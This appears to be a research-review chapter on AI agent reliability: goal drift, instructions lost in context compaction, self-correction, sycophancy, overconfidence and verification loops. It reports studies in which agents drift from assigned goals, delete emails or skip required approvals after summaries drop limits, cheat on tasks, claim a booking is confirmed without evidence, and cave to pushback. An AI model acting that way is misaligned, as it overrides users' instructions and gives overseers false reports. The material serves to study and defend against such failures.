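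### Does the goal drift?

An agent can also stop pursuing its assigned goal even when it has an accurate picture of its environment. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent had standing instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals, so the researchers could infer the agent's goal from its purchases. An agent that put 80% of its available budget into stocks that served its assigned goal when it was under no pressure, but 60% when it was under pressure, would have a drift score of 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

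The pressure came from news reports and emails, none of which directly told the agent to change its goal. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might get a message from a pension fund that needed better returns. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models' final drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other.

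In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means of cutting emissions later, then switch to cutting them. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse most agents did after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 simulations. But with pressure added and the longest first phase, 64 steps, it had a drift score of 0.72 for failing to sell its old stocks. The other models also tended to fail more by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

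Agents seem to drift because they continue the pattern of their own earlier behavior, much as the models in the adding task continued a pattern of wrong sums. To test whether the distance between the instructions and the latest step was the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated one meaningless piece of text. Most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings, the agents got worse as the number of such replies increased. Clearing the conversation while keeping the portfolio also removed the trend. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations in the random-string test were not statistically significant.

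Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally adopted its behavior. Thinking models usually identified the right goal, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it. In the version with a planned switch of goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

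Handovers of this kind are common, for instance when one agent resumes another's unfinished work. A transcript full of bad decisions can therefore do damage even if the new agent would never have made those decisions itself. But a low score doesn't always mean that the agent's goal has changed. GPT-5 mini no longer followed the goal perfectly when Menon and colleagues left out the sentence saying that the budget included stocks already held, so the drop was at least partly due to the instructions.

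The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure from messages and patient deaths to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect that the task was easier because it only involved sorting a queue. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted here, since a drift score measures departure from the assigned goal, whether or not that goal is good.

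The values a model acquired in training seem to affect when it drifts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a rule that favored one value over another. One rule had the agent save time by relying on a cached login instead of checking it again before each sensitive operation. Comments in the code opposed the rule, at first as friendly tips and sometimes as urgent compliance notices. At first GPT-5 mini never broke the login rule, but by the ninth task it did so in every run. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, it mostly followed the rule.

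Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise gave up rules that conflicted with privacy or the safe handling of passwords, but only under pressure. In one experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 instead exported personal data that it had been told to anonymize. The experiments used small projects and only ten runs per condition. The comments also accumulated as the tasks went on, so we can't tell how much of the increase is due to time and how much to added pressure. It also isn't obvious that the agents did wrong. A programmer who found a notice that auditors had banned the export of personal data might reasonably stop exporting it, but this is dangerous because anyone who can edit the code can write such a notice.

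None of these experiments gives a general rate of drift per step. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports results from a simulation of 847 workflows, which modeled the behavior of agents instead of running them. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate fell by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how quickly real agents drift.

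### Losing the goal and losing what it refers to

Suppose a traveler with two bookings asks an agent to cancel the one in Lyon. The agent might cancel the one in Paris, or it might get absorbed in comparing refund rules and never cancel anything. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) argues that studies of goal drift mix up these two failures. In binding drift, the agent still has its goal but connects it to the wrong object. In commitment drift, the goal no longer affects what the agent does. The harness can address binding drift by placing the goal next to the object it refers to in the model's input at every turn, and commitment drift by keeping the plan in a separate store that the agent consults before acting.

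Arjmandi built both remedies into an agent that played simple interactive games and switched them off one at a time. The agent abandoned its plan at 0% of the steps that counted with the plan store on, and at 100% with it off. It made no binding errors in either case, or when Arjmandi switched off the remedy for them.

The result is less decisive than it sounds. When the store was off, the program still computed the plan that the full system would have made but did not show it to the agent. The agent could hardly follow a plan it had never seen, so a score near 100% is roughly what the design would lead one to expect. Binding errors could not show up, because ordinary code checked which object each action would hit. The main comparison rests on one game with three runs per condition, one of which gave no usable score, and the agent did not complete a level in any of the study's 52 runs. The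 distinction is useful for diagnosing a failure, but the experiment does not establish how often either kind occurs.

### What a summary leaves out

A commitment can also disappear because the harness removes it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, many harnesses have a model summarize it and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent has no way of knowing that the instruction existed.

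In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced an incident of this kind. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they prompted it to carry on with a message such as "continue," and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the summary.

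A broader test inserted similar instructions into long conversations and used several programs to summarize the conversations. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions. On one set of agent transcripts, retention reached about 90% when the original text was short, but fell as the text grew to ten times that length, because the summaries stayed about the same size and had to leave out more.

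Real sessions lose a smaller share of instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction, and 81% of them survived. The gap is large, but the two studies count different things. Wang and colleagues mostly inserted a single instruction at the beginning of a conversation about something else, whereas many constraints in the coding sessions described the product, and an agent can recover those from the files it has already written. Instructions about how to work and what not to do leave no trace in the files, and the summaries dropped them about six times as often as constraints describing the product. In the paper's own experiments, agents began to cheat on their tasks before the first compaction, so instructions lost in compaction cannot explain how the cheating started.

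Serious consequences can follow when a summary keeps an agent's goal but drops the limits on it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that has to restore a broken service by returning to an earlier version, but first needs approval from the person responsible for releases. A summary that mentions the broken service and the earlier version but omits the approval still reads like a complete description of the job. Agents never overstepped their limits when the summary included them, but did so in up to 87% of cases when it left them out.

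Wang and colleagues propose extracting such instructions from the conversation and attaching them unchanged to every summary. This preserved over 90% of them, and in multiple-choice tests the models then chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time. In the inbox experiment, however, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, perhaps because the summary now described the task as deleting them. Having the harness withhold the delete tool until the user approves would be safer for an action that is hard to undo.

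## Can an agent correct itself by thinking again?

The simplest remedy for an agent's errors is to have the model review its work. This requires no new tool or second model, and a harness can simply add a line such as "check your answer" to the conversation. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside help in finding its mistakes.

### What thinking cannot supply

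Suppose an agent tries to pay a supplier €200 and the connection times out before the bank replies. The payment may have gone through, or the request may never have reached the bank. In both cases, the agent's conversation contains the same request and timeout error. The model's next output depends only on that conversation and some randomness, so more reasoning can't show whether the payment went through.

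Reasoning can still improve the agent's guess. It may bring up the fact that most payments that time out have gone through. If 70% of them have, an agent that assumes success will be right 70% of the time, and further reasoning can't improve on that. Reasoning may also lead the agent to check the account's transactions before paying again, but then the answer comes from the check.

In symbols, let $S$ be the hidden state, $H$ the conversation so far, and $C$ the reasoning that a fixed model produces from $H$. Then

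$$I(S; C \mid H) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much reading $C$ reduces uncertainty about $S$ for someone who already knows $H$. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves this for a model that tries to diagnose a pupil's misconception from their answer to an algebra problem. The model gets no new information about the pupil by reasoning longer, but it can by seeing another of the pupil's answers.

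*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a general limit from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model's output cannot contain more information about the right answer than its input does, however large the model is. Tool results and retrieved documents raise the limit because they add to the input. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same theorem to verification and concludes that a check is redundant if it rereads the same signal.

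That conclusion holds for an ideal reader, but models often fail to use what they have read. For example, a request to factor 8,633 contains everything needed to find the answer, 89 × 97, yet a model may get it wrong at first and right after more work. Rethinking should therefore help with slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and with contradictions, such as a return flight that leaves before the outbound one. It should help most when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as with factoring, where multiplying 89 by 97 takes much less work than finding the factors.

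### The early experiments

A second look can also spoil a correct answer. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the second look fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy afterward is $p(1-b) + (1-p)f$, which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, rethinking its answers raises its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones, because it starts with nine right answers for every wrong one.

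In 2023, models generally failed to correct their reasoning by thinking again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. They used school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on the math problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on the math problems, but from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look plausible, and a request to reconsider may push the model toward one of them.

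Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same three benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model only tried again when it was wrong. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA this way. But each question has five options, so guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would have raised its score to 87.9% after two rounds. Most of the gain could therefore have come from being told which answers were wrong, and an agent without ground truth can't get that information.

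The FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a user questions a model's answer. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then replied with one of five challenges. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

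The models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so it still lost more correct answers than it gained. FlipFlop also measures something different from private reflection, because the model is responding to a user's doubt, which is normally evidence of a mistake. In this experiment it wasn't, because the simulated user challenged right and wrong answers alike.

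In 2024, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attributed the earlier losses to two features of the setup. Huang and colleagues' main prompt told the model to "find problems" with its answer, which implies that the answer has problems. They had also run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, which makes the model's choice of words partly random. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and removed any wording that hinted at whether the answer was right or wrong. GPT-4's average score across several benchmarks then rose from 89.1% to 89.7%, whereas it fell to 80.5% with the "find problems" prompt. Three other models gained about one point each.

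The two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 at zero temperature, with a milder request to "verify whether your answer is correct". After one round, its accuracy fell by 0.5 points on the math problems and 2.5 points on CommonSenseQA. So neutral wording prevents most of the harm, but neither study gives much reason to expect a large benefit for these models.

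### Models trained to reason

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) has a model revise its own attempts and directly rewards it for fixing errors. Models without this training often made their answers worse when asked to reflect. The training improved both their self-correction and their first attempts.

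*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models recover from errors planted in their own answers. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5% when it answered directly and 89.4% when it reasoned first. Adding the word "Wait" raised its score to 79.3% without reasoning. The word carries no information about the problem, so the model must already have been able to find errors that it missed when it answered directly. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found some recovery in every model it tested, although planted errors lowered the accuracy of all except DeepSeek-R1.

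Once a reasoning model has reached an answer, however, further thought rarely changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the reflections after the first complete answer confirmed that answer, and mostly less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers. In two models compared before and after reinforcement learning, the accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1. The study counted only reflections after the first complete answer, so it missed any errors the models corrected before then. Reinforcement learning may well have taught the models to correct themselves earlier.

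Reviewing an answer in a separate step still helps when the answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Finding the values can take a long search, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The table compares these problems with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

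| Model | Satisfiability, first → revised | BBEH multiple choice, first → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |

The results differ because revision can also make correct answers wrong. On the satisfiability problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 17.9% of all answers and made no correct answers wrong. On the BBEH questions, it corrected 12.75% of all answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether sampling several answers would have done as well as revising one, so some of the benefit may come from simply having another try.

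Rethinking is less effective when the model has to produce something that meets loosely defined requirements. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models write test questions under a set of rules and then reflect on their attempts. Pass rates rose somewhat, but 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the same kind of failure. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini restated the rule against copying existing questions and then chose an existing question. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models.

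Newer models also differ in how they respond to a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without a user's objection to measure its effect on eleven models. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. Under four of the six polite objections, it showed its work in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% without an objection, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without recalculating, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting changed answers alone would not distinguish these two behaviors.

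*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that under repeated pushback, a reasoning model can reach the right answer in its reasoning and then give a wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from the Qwen3 family.

### Does the agent know when it has failed?

An agent that can't fix an error could still warn that there probably is one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks. Another copy of the same model, which could browse the code but not run the tests, then read each patch and estimated the probability that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its patches worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

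Correcting for overconfidence isn't enough, because a model that always answered "35%" would be right on average but useless for finding the bad patches. A better measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss scores 50%. The three models scored between 51% and 58% after reading the patches, and slightly better, between 53% and 64%, when they estimated the odds before any work had begun. The difference isn't statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch may reassure the reviewer. During the work, Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, and on average it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones.

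Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and raised Claude's AUROC from 55% to 64%. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so it got no better at telling them apart. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found stated confidence too high, but describes it as useful for ranking cases by risk. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents misjudged their own scores less when given more information, while more reasoning had almost no effect, which is consistent with the information argument.

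### Agreement among samples

Another way to look for errors is to run the model several times and compare the answers. The self-consistency method then takes the most common one. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on math problems from 76.7% with one answer to 88.2% with nine. A debate among three copies of the model also used nine answers but reached only 83.0%.

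Voting helps agents much less. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required search and retrieval tools. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong. When a model took no more than two different sequences of actions over the ten runs, it was right on 82% to 87% of questions, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more. Accepting an answer only if three runs agreed raised three of the models' accuracy on the questions they answered to 87% or 88%, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one point.

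Part of the reason is that hard questions cause both disagreement and errors. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between agreement and accuracy weakened, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it disappeared. This matters little if the aim is just to decide which answers to distrust.

Samples from one model can agree and still be wrong because their errors aren't independent. If three runs each had an independent 20% chance of failing, all three would fail in only 0.8% of cases. In practice, the runs share training and instructions, and often see the same misleading observations. If a tool falsely reports that a payment succeeded, every run that reads the report is likely to treat the payment as complete. Mehta found consistent but wrong behavior on 5.5% to 10% of questions, and this behavior accounted for 61% of Claude's errors.

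More samples don't solve this, because they only improve the estimate of which answer the model gives most often. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of three samples will be right 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven only 25%.

Studies differ on whether agreement is a better signal than stated confidence. Mehta found AUROCs of 65% to 74% for agreement and 48% to 55% for stated confidence. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested five models on tasks such as airline and retail support. Agreement was often the best signal there too, but in most settings a model's assessment of its own transcript was the strongest of the methods that needed little compute. No method was reliable for every model and task, so anyone relying on one should first test it on their own agent.

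Repeating a run can also repeat its side effects. Mehta's agents only searched and read documents, but an agent that pays a supplier would pay again on each run. To avoid this, the harness would have to compare proposed actions before carrying any out, or run the agent on copies of the environment.

### What it costs to remove an error

In Kang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 wrote another 3,114 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem on average after its first answer, and its accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.6%. That works out to about 208,000 extra tokens for each error removed, as many as it would use for 29 first attempts. Across the eight models, the figure ranges from 31,000 to 216,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, DeepSeek-R1's extra reflection would add half a minute to each problem, or about 35 minutes per error removed.

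The number of extra calls needed to remove one error depends heavily on how easy the answers are to check. In Stav and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V3.1 used one extra call per satisfiability problem, or about seven for each error removed. On a set of expert-level questions, it used two extra calls per question and accuracy rose by 6.5 points, which works out to about 31 extra calls for each error removed. The 2023 version of GPT-4 made more errors on the math problems with five calls than with one, so there is no such figure for it.

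Producing warnings also costs money. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, an ordinary review cost $0.23 per patch and a bug hunt cost $0.52. Running an agent three times to check for agreement triples its cost. In contrast, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* found that giving agents more information made them cheaper and faster.

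## What can be read back from the environment?

An agent can't tell by reasoning whether a €200 payment that timed out went through, but it can check the account's transactions. This read-back should use a route independent of the one used to make the change. Designers can add several other checks, which cover different parts of the state and require different amounts of resources.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss | Main cost |
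|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code or status message | Errors that the program itself noticed | Success at the wrong thing, or a lost reply | Almost nothing |
| Read-back | A missing or wrong change | Damage outside the record it fetches | An extra call, sometimes a wait |
| Before-and-after comparison | Every change in the part it covers | Changes elsewhere | Access to the whole state and a list of expected changes |
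| Condition on an action | Results that break a written rule | Whatever the rule leaves out | Writing rules for each tool |
| Test | Wrong behavior in the cases it tries | Other cases, and misunderstandings that code and test share | Writing and running it |
| Recalculation | Results that don't follow from the inputs | Wrong inputs, or the wrong calculation | A second program |
| Simulation | Bad consequences of a plan before anyone carries it out | Whatever the model of the world omits | Building and validating the model |

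### Did the action happen?

The harness receives exit codes anyway, but they only show whether a program noticed an error. A command that copies last year's price list instead of this year's finishes with code zero. Replies from online services can mislead in more ways. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four:

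- The reply times out although the server has carried out the request.
- The server makes the change, but a read immediately afterward still returns the old value.
- The server carries out only part of the request and may still report success.
- The request fails because another program has changed the record since the agent last read it.

One remedy for ambiguous tool replies is a wrapper around each tool. After such a reply, the wrapper waits, reads the state and compares it with the action's expected result. It marks whether the action took effect as true, false or unknown, and repeats the action only if the answer is false. It also gives each request an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognize a repeat and apply the request only once.

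A test of the wrapper used Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated service. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, set its status to active and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, with a 35% probability of timeouts, simple retrying led the agent to duplicate an action in 72% of 25 runs. With the wrapper, the duplication rate fell to 20%, and task success rose from 64% to 100%.

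The success rate was 100% even though a fifth of the runs produced duplicates, probably because the success condition covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages. Under that condition, a run that sends two welcome messages still counts as a success. Conditions can also miss partial work. In the second task, recording an invoice, a check that the row exists would accept a row with the wrong amount.

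Most of the benefit seems to have come from not repeating actions that had already worked. In a separate test, agents that checked the state and never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for agents that checked and then retried if necessary, and 58% for agents that retried without checking.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, made a service sometimes report success for a request that had failed, or failure for one that had worked. Letting agents verify the resulting state reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points on average across three models, though the benefit depended strongly on the model. Because the faults were deliberate, the figure doesn't show how much agents would gain in ordinary use. Wang also points out that an agent doesn't always need to know what happened. An idempotency key makes it safe to resend a payment without knowing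 whether the first attempt went through.

A read-back helps only if the agent uses what it returns. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights on a website. The agent clicked, waited without requesting a snapshot of the page, and announced "Perfect!" It then added two events to a real Google Calendar, with flight times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", although no snapshot supported the reservation.

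A harness can require confirmation of a result before using it. In *ToolGate* (2026), each tool has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy before the harness updates its record of the state. If the postcondition fails, the harness tries another suitable tool, and it reports failure when none is left. However, the algorithm applies the postcondition to the tool's own reply and the recorded state, so a false confirmation from the tool could pass. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) calls for separate confirmation, such as a callback from the service or the user's explicit approval. Someone has to write the preconditions and postconditions for every tool, which *Contract2Tool* (2026) tries to automate by deriving them from observable evidence about the tools.

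### What else changed?

Suppose an agent asks an editor to insert a paragraph after line 12, but the file has changed and line 12 is now in the middle of a table. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls this a silent failure, because the edit takes effect in the wrong place without an error. A read-back that only searches for the new paragraph will find it and miss the broken table. Comparing the whole file before and after shows both the new paragraph and the broken table.

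Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply this comparison to office software. They built copies of four services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. Each copy stores its state in database tables. The test program saves every table before the agent starts and again after it finishes, then computes

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}}.$$

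One set contains the rows that exist only after the agent has acted, a second contains those that existed only before, and a third contains those that kept their identifier but changed their content. In one of the 224 tasks, the agent must delete a misfiled copy of a document and add a tag to the correctly filed one, so the program checks for one deleted file and one changed file.

ThinkingBox-Bench and Agent-Diff both grade agents by their final records, but Agent-Diff explicitly penalizes side effects. Every change must match an expected one or affect a field that the test ignores, such as the time of the last update. Any other change, such as deleting an unrelated file, gives the agent a score of zero on the task, even if it meets eight of ten requirements.

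In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize files into a "hub" using API commands that Box introduced in 2025. Without documentation, it tried the commands for a different feature, received empty replies and declared the task complete. With documentation, it used the right commands and listed the hub's contents before finishing. Looking up a correct value after an error correlated with higher scores in eight of the nine models tested, and repeating the same call correlated with lower scores in eight. These correlations don't prove that looking up values raised the scores, since agents may repeat calls more on tasks they can't do.

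The full comparison is hard to use outside a test. Pysklo and colleagues could save every table because they had built the services, but a company that uses Slack can read only what Slack's interface returns. Its employees also change records while the agent works, so a comparison would mix their changes with the agent's. Someone also has to know in advance which changes to expect, which is easy for a refund of a fixed amount but not for a request to tidy up a calendar. An agent can still list a folder before and after moving files, and stop if anything unexpected has disappeared.

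### Does the result work?

For software, the usual check is a test. In the newsletter article *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends a small number of end-to-end tests, which follow the steps a user would take, such as signing up, putting an item in the cart, paying and looking for the confirmation. They exercise the whole system but run slowly and sometimes fail for unrelated reasons. A unit test runs faster because it examines one part and often replaces the rest with a simple stand-in. However, it can pass while the real system is broken, especially if an agent wrote both the code and the test from the same misunderstanding.

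Two other kinds of test depend less on the examples an agent chooses. A property test states a rule, such as that an account balance never becomes negative, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. When an agent replaces an old system, a comparison test gives both versions the same random inputs and compares the outputs. The comparison will preserve any mistakes in the old system, though, and a property test covers only the rules that someone wrote down. Agents can also pass a test without doing the job it is meant to check. Osmani's advice comes from engineering experience and doesn't include measurements of how many errors each kind of test catches.

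Recalculation repeats a computation with a different program, and simulation predicts what would happen if someone carried out a plan. Both can expose a language model's numerical mistakes, but they won't reveal that the agent started with the wrong numbers. If a client wants a nine-meter beam and the agent enters six, an accurate simulation will show that the six-meter beam is safe.

### Execute, observe, compare, correct

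A check improves the outcome only if something happens when it fails. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a verification loop with four stages. For the €200 payment, they would be:

1. Execute: the agent sends the payment.
2. Observe: the harness fetches the account's transactions from the bank.
3. Compare: a verifier, meaning any program, model or person that accepts or rejects work, compares the recipient, amount and number of payments with the invoice.
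4. Correct: if the payment is missing, the agent sends it again. If it appears twice, the agent asks for one to be returned.

After a correction, the loop goes back to observing, because the correction may also have failed.

An agent should check its actions by a route independent of the one it used to act, because the fault that caused an error can also hide it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a classic paper on computer networks, Saltzer et al. consider copying a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, the software may miscopy the data, the processor may have a brief fault, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash partway through. Checking only the network would miss most of these faults.

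*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* proposes checking a transferred file after it has been written to disk. The receiving computer reads the file back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents. The sending computer compares this with the original file's checksum. Calculating the checksum from the data still in the receiver's memory would be faster but would miss a failure to write the file to disk.

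The observation also has to include the part of the environment that the task concerns. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a spreadsheet cell showing 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number. The two look the same in a screenshot, but reading the saved file shows which it is. The screenshot is better evidence of how a chart looks.

### When does checking do more good than harm?

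Suppose a step comes out right with probability $p$, and a verifier then examines it. Let $c$ be the catch rate, the chance that it flags a wrong step, and $r$ the chance that the agent then fixes it. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags a correct step, and $b$ the chance that the needless correction damages the step. (The letters $f$ and $b$ had other meanings in the formula for rethinking an answer.)

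A correct step becomes wrong only if the verifier flags it and the correction then damages it, which has probability $fb$. Correct steps that survive therefore contribute $p(1-fb)$ to the new success rate. A wrong step becomes right only if the verifier flags it and the agent fixes it, which contributes $(1-p)cr$. The chance that the step is right after the check is the sum:

$$p' = p(1-fb) + (1-p)cr.$$

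If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.95$, a verifier catches 20% of its errors ($c = 0.2$) with no false alarms, and the agent fixes 75% of the errors caught ($r = 0.75$), then the chance of getting a step right rises to $p' = 0.9575$. The chance of getting ten steps right rises from 60% to 65%. If the verifier caught 80% of the errors, the chance of getting all ten right would be 82%.

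Now suppose the verifier still catches 20% of the errors but also flags 5% of correct steps, and half of the needless corrections do damage. Then $p'$ falls to about 0.934 and the chance of ten correct steps falls to 50%, so the agent would do better without the loop. The loop helps only if

$$(1-p)cr > pfb.$$

With these values, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 1.6%. As with rethinking, the limit is strict because the agent gets 19 steps right for every one it gets wrong. A more accurate agent needs a verifier with an even lower false-alarm rate, or a way to undo needless corrections.

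Dastidar argues that the benefit of a loop grows with the length of the task. This is true of the relative benefit, which each extra step multiplies by $p'/p$. In the first example, however, the benefit in percentage points peaks at about 6 points for a 21-step task and shrinks on longer tasks, because even with the loop the agent rarely gets every step right.

### A spreadsheet agent that recalculates its work

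Dastidar measured most of these quantities in Leni, an AI business analyst. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells it. The test used 400 tasks from the benchmark SpreadsheetBench Verified, in which an attempt passes only if every cell in the answer area matches a reference file.

Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook with a tool that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so a formula can look right and still produce a wrong value. After each edit, the spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculates the workbook, and separate code reads the values back. A small model trained for this purpose compares them with what the user asked for. If it flags a discrepancy, Opus tries to fix it. The loop runs at most twice.

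The loop ran on 397 of the tasks, with these results:

| | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier flagged it | 0 | 8 |

The verifier flagged 8 of 40 errors (20%), and Opus repaired 6 of the 8. It raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even at that rate, if half of the needless corrections did damage, the loop would break fewer than 0.5% of the workbooks, compared with the 1.5% it repaired.

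The whole system passed 91.25% of the tasks, 11 points more than Opus 4.6 scored on the public leaderboard with a minimal prompt. Of these 11 points, 9.5 came from the prompts and software around the model, and only 1.5 from the verification loop. The baseline was not rerun under the same conditions, so the 11-point difference is less certain than the count of six repairs.

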